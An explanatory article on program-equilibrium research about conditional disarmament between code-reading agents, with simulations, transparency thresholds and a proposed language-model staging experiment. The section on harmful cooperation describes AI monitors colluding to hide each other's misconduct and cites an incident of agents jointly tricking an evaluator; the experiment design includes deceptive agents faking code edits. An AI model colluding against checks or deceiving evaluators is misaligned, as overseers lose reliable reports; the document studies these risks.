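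One of the new results is the outcome when DUPOC meets CUPOD. DUPOC stays armed unless it can prove that the other program will disarm, and CUPOD disarms unless it can prove that the other will stay armed. Critch and colleagues had listed this as an open problem. The solution relies on the fact that swapping "disarm" and "stay armed" throughout either program's text turns it into the other program.

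The same swap turns any proof about these programs into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. Applying it to both programs must therefore reverse both actions. But the swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the two must always take opposite actions. DUPOC never disarms for a program that stays armed, so DUPOC stays armed and CUPOD disarms. In the disarmament example, DUPOC gets 4 and CUPOD gets −12.

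Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that a proof search fails. For example, DBot, based on an entry in the 2013 tournament, runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite. DUPOC stays armed against DefectBot, so DBot disarms for DUPOC. To disarm in return, DUPOC would have to prove that its own search finds nothing when it faces DefectBot. DUPOC can only consider proofs of up to *k* characters, and proving that this search fails might take more than *k*.

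The same question affects PrudentBot, which also refuses to disarm for programs that disarm for everyone. Duclaux and colleagues built the version with limited proof searches that Critch and colleagues had asked for. Two copies of this version disarm for each other only if the proof of a failed search fits within their limit. Otherwise both stay armed and get −8. DUPOC doesn't have this problem with a copy of itself, so it is the safer choice for two strangers.

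### Which programs spread

Duclaux and colleagues used the known outcomes to study which of eight programs would succeed in a population. The eight included DUPOC, CUPOD, DefectBot, CooperateBot and one that follows the rule of the 2013 sample entry. The payoffs in the game were 3, 2, 0 and −1. Multiplying these by 4 and subtracting 8 gives 4, 0, −8 and −12, so the game is the disarmament example on a different scale.

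With all code visible, the game has equilibria in which the programs always cooperate, equilibria in which they never do, and one in which both cooperate with probability 11/18. The researchers simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures of programs to see which equilibrium each would reach. A program's share grew whenever it earned more than the population's average.

All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and the 2013 sample rule. Those two do as well as DUPOC among cooperators, but some programs in the set can exploit them, and none can exploit DUPOC.

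The result was fairly robust. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5% when the researchers added two hostile programs, one of which cooperated with every program except DUPOC. If proofs of failed searches are short enough to fit within the limit, the share for the original eight programs is 95.9%.

This partly answers the objection that mutual armament remains an equilibrium even when agents can read each other. Programs that disarm conditionally can spread from almost any starting mixture, as long as encounters are frequent and successful programs multiply. Two designers who each get one attempt can't rely on that process, although they could simulate it before choosing.

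### When agents see only part of each other

Real agents would rarely see everything. In the second part of their study, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it is facing. The probabilities favour programs that resemble the real opponent. If the opponent is program *j*, the probability assigned to program *m* is proportional to

exp(−*d*(*j*, *m*)/*T*),

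where *d* is the distance between the two programs and *T* controls how blurred the picture is. One version measures distance by behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. The other compares the structure of their code.

A program then adds up the probabilities of all the opponents for which it would disarm, and disarms if the total reaches a fixed level of caution. With a caution of 0.8, for example, it disarms if it is at least 80% sure that it faces such an opponent. DUPOC can now mistakenly disarm for a program that stays armed, if that program looks enough like a cooperative one.

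The researchers define transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average:

*t* = 1 − *H*/log₂ *N*.

Here *N* is the number of programs and *H* is the average remaining uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely programs give three bits of uncertainty, equivalent to three yes-or-no questions. At 48% transparency, the information removes about one and a half of those bits.

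The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, both programs defect in every equilibrium at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling and both programs cooperated about a fifth of the time.

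Two agents could therefore cooperate without seeing each other clearly, but only if they accept some risk, because certainty requires complete transparency. This fits the earlier calculation that a check can deter cheating even if it misses many cheats.

The simple pattern depends on proofs that a search failed being too long. If those proofs are short enough, full cooperation still prevails at high transparency. But at the higher levels of caution, it can also appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and return as transparency rises further.

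The choice of programs matters more for two strangers. None of the eight programs is a defector designed to resemble DUPOC. A cheat could write one with nearly the same code as DUPOC, or one that behaves like DUPOC against every opponent except the real one. The thresholds are therefore best read as a result about programs that are observed imperfectly but aren't designed to deceive. None of the players were language models either, although the researchers expect transparency to have a similar effect on them.

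### Cooperation that harms other people

Duclaux and colleagues regard cooperation of this kind mainly as a danger. Some AI safety methods have one system check or challenge another. If each has an incentive to report the other's misconduct but both prefer that neither does, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation means that both keep quiet. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion because it defeats the purpose of the check. They cite reports of an incident in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

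The mathematics is the same whether two agents give up threats or agree to hide misconduct, because the payoffs count only those two agents. For example, two sales agents might give up their threats to undercut each other, at their customers' expense. A designer who wants agents to give up threats would let them read each other's code, while one who relies on them to inspect each other would restrict what they can learn. It would therefore be unwise to give the same pair both jobs.

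### A small test of staging

These studies test whether agents can read each other and cooperate conditionally. None tests staged self-editing or has software agents give up threats step by step. The nearest evidence on gradual steps comes from experiments with people, who could not edit themselves or read each other's intentions.

A small experiment could fill the gap by having two language-model agents play the disarmament example once. Each agent would start with a short program that controls its four units, and could give up units only by editing that program to lower the number it may use. The experimenters' software would make every genuine reduction permanent. After each edit, there would be an 80% chance that the software publishes both agents' true limits.

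Half the partners would have instructions to be honest. The other half could deceive, for example by presenting a program that appears to lower its limit but doesn't. The experiment would need three treatments.

| Treatment | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| One exchange | Read each other's proposed program once, then make one edit that gives up all four units |
| Repeated reading | Read and question each other's proposed program ten times, then make the same single edit |
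| Staged editing | Give up 0.1 units, then 0.3, 0.9 and 1.35, then half as much each time, reading the new program before each of the first ten edits |

An agent could stop at any point. In the staged treatment, the encounter would continue after each edit with 99% probability, so no edit would be certain to be the last. Staging also gives agents more chances to read, so the experimenters would need the second treatment to tell whether an improvement came from the small steps or from the extra inspections.

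The main measure would be the honest agents' average payoff, calculated separately for honest and deceptive partners. Two honest agents that completed a single exchange would get 0 each. Staging would lower this to about −0.25, because some encounters would end early. Against a partner that fakes every reduction and whose disguise always works, an honest agent would get −12 from a single exchange but about −8.2 from staging. A cleverer cheat might make the first two reductions honestly and fake the rest, leaving the honest agent with about −8.4.

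On those figures, staging would be worthwhile if more than about 6% of partners were deceptive. If reading alone caught 90% of the disguises, that threshold would rise to about 40%. The value of staging therefore depends heavily on how well language models can read code written to fool them, which the experiment would also measure. A few hundred encounters per treatment should be enough to detect differences of this size.

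The clearest evidence against staging would be that honest agents do no better with it than with repeated reading followed by a single exchange, since the small steps would then add delay without adding protection. It would also count against staging if pairs of honest agents often stopped while they still held most of their units, because they would have missed a chance to disarm together by guarding against cheating that neither intended.
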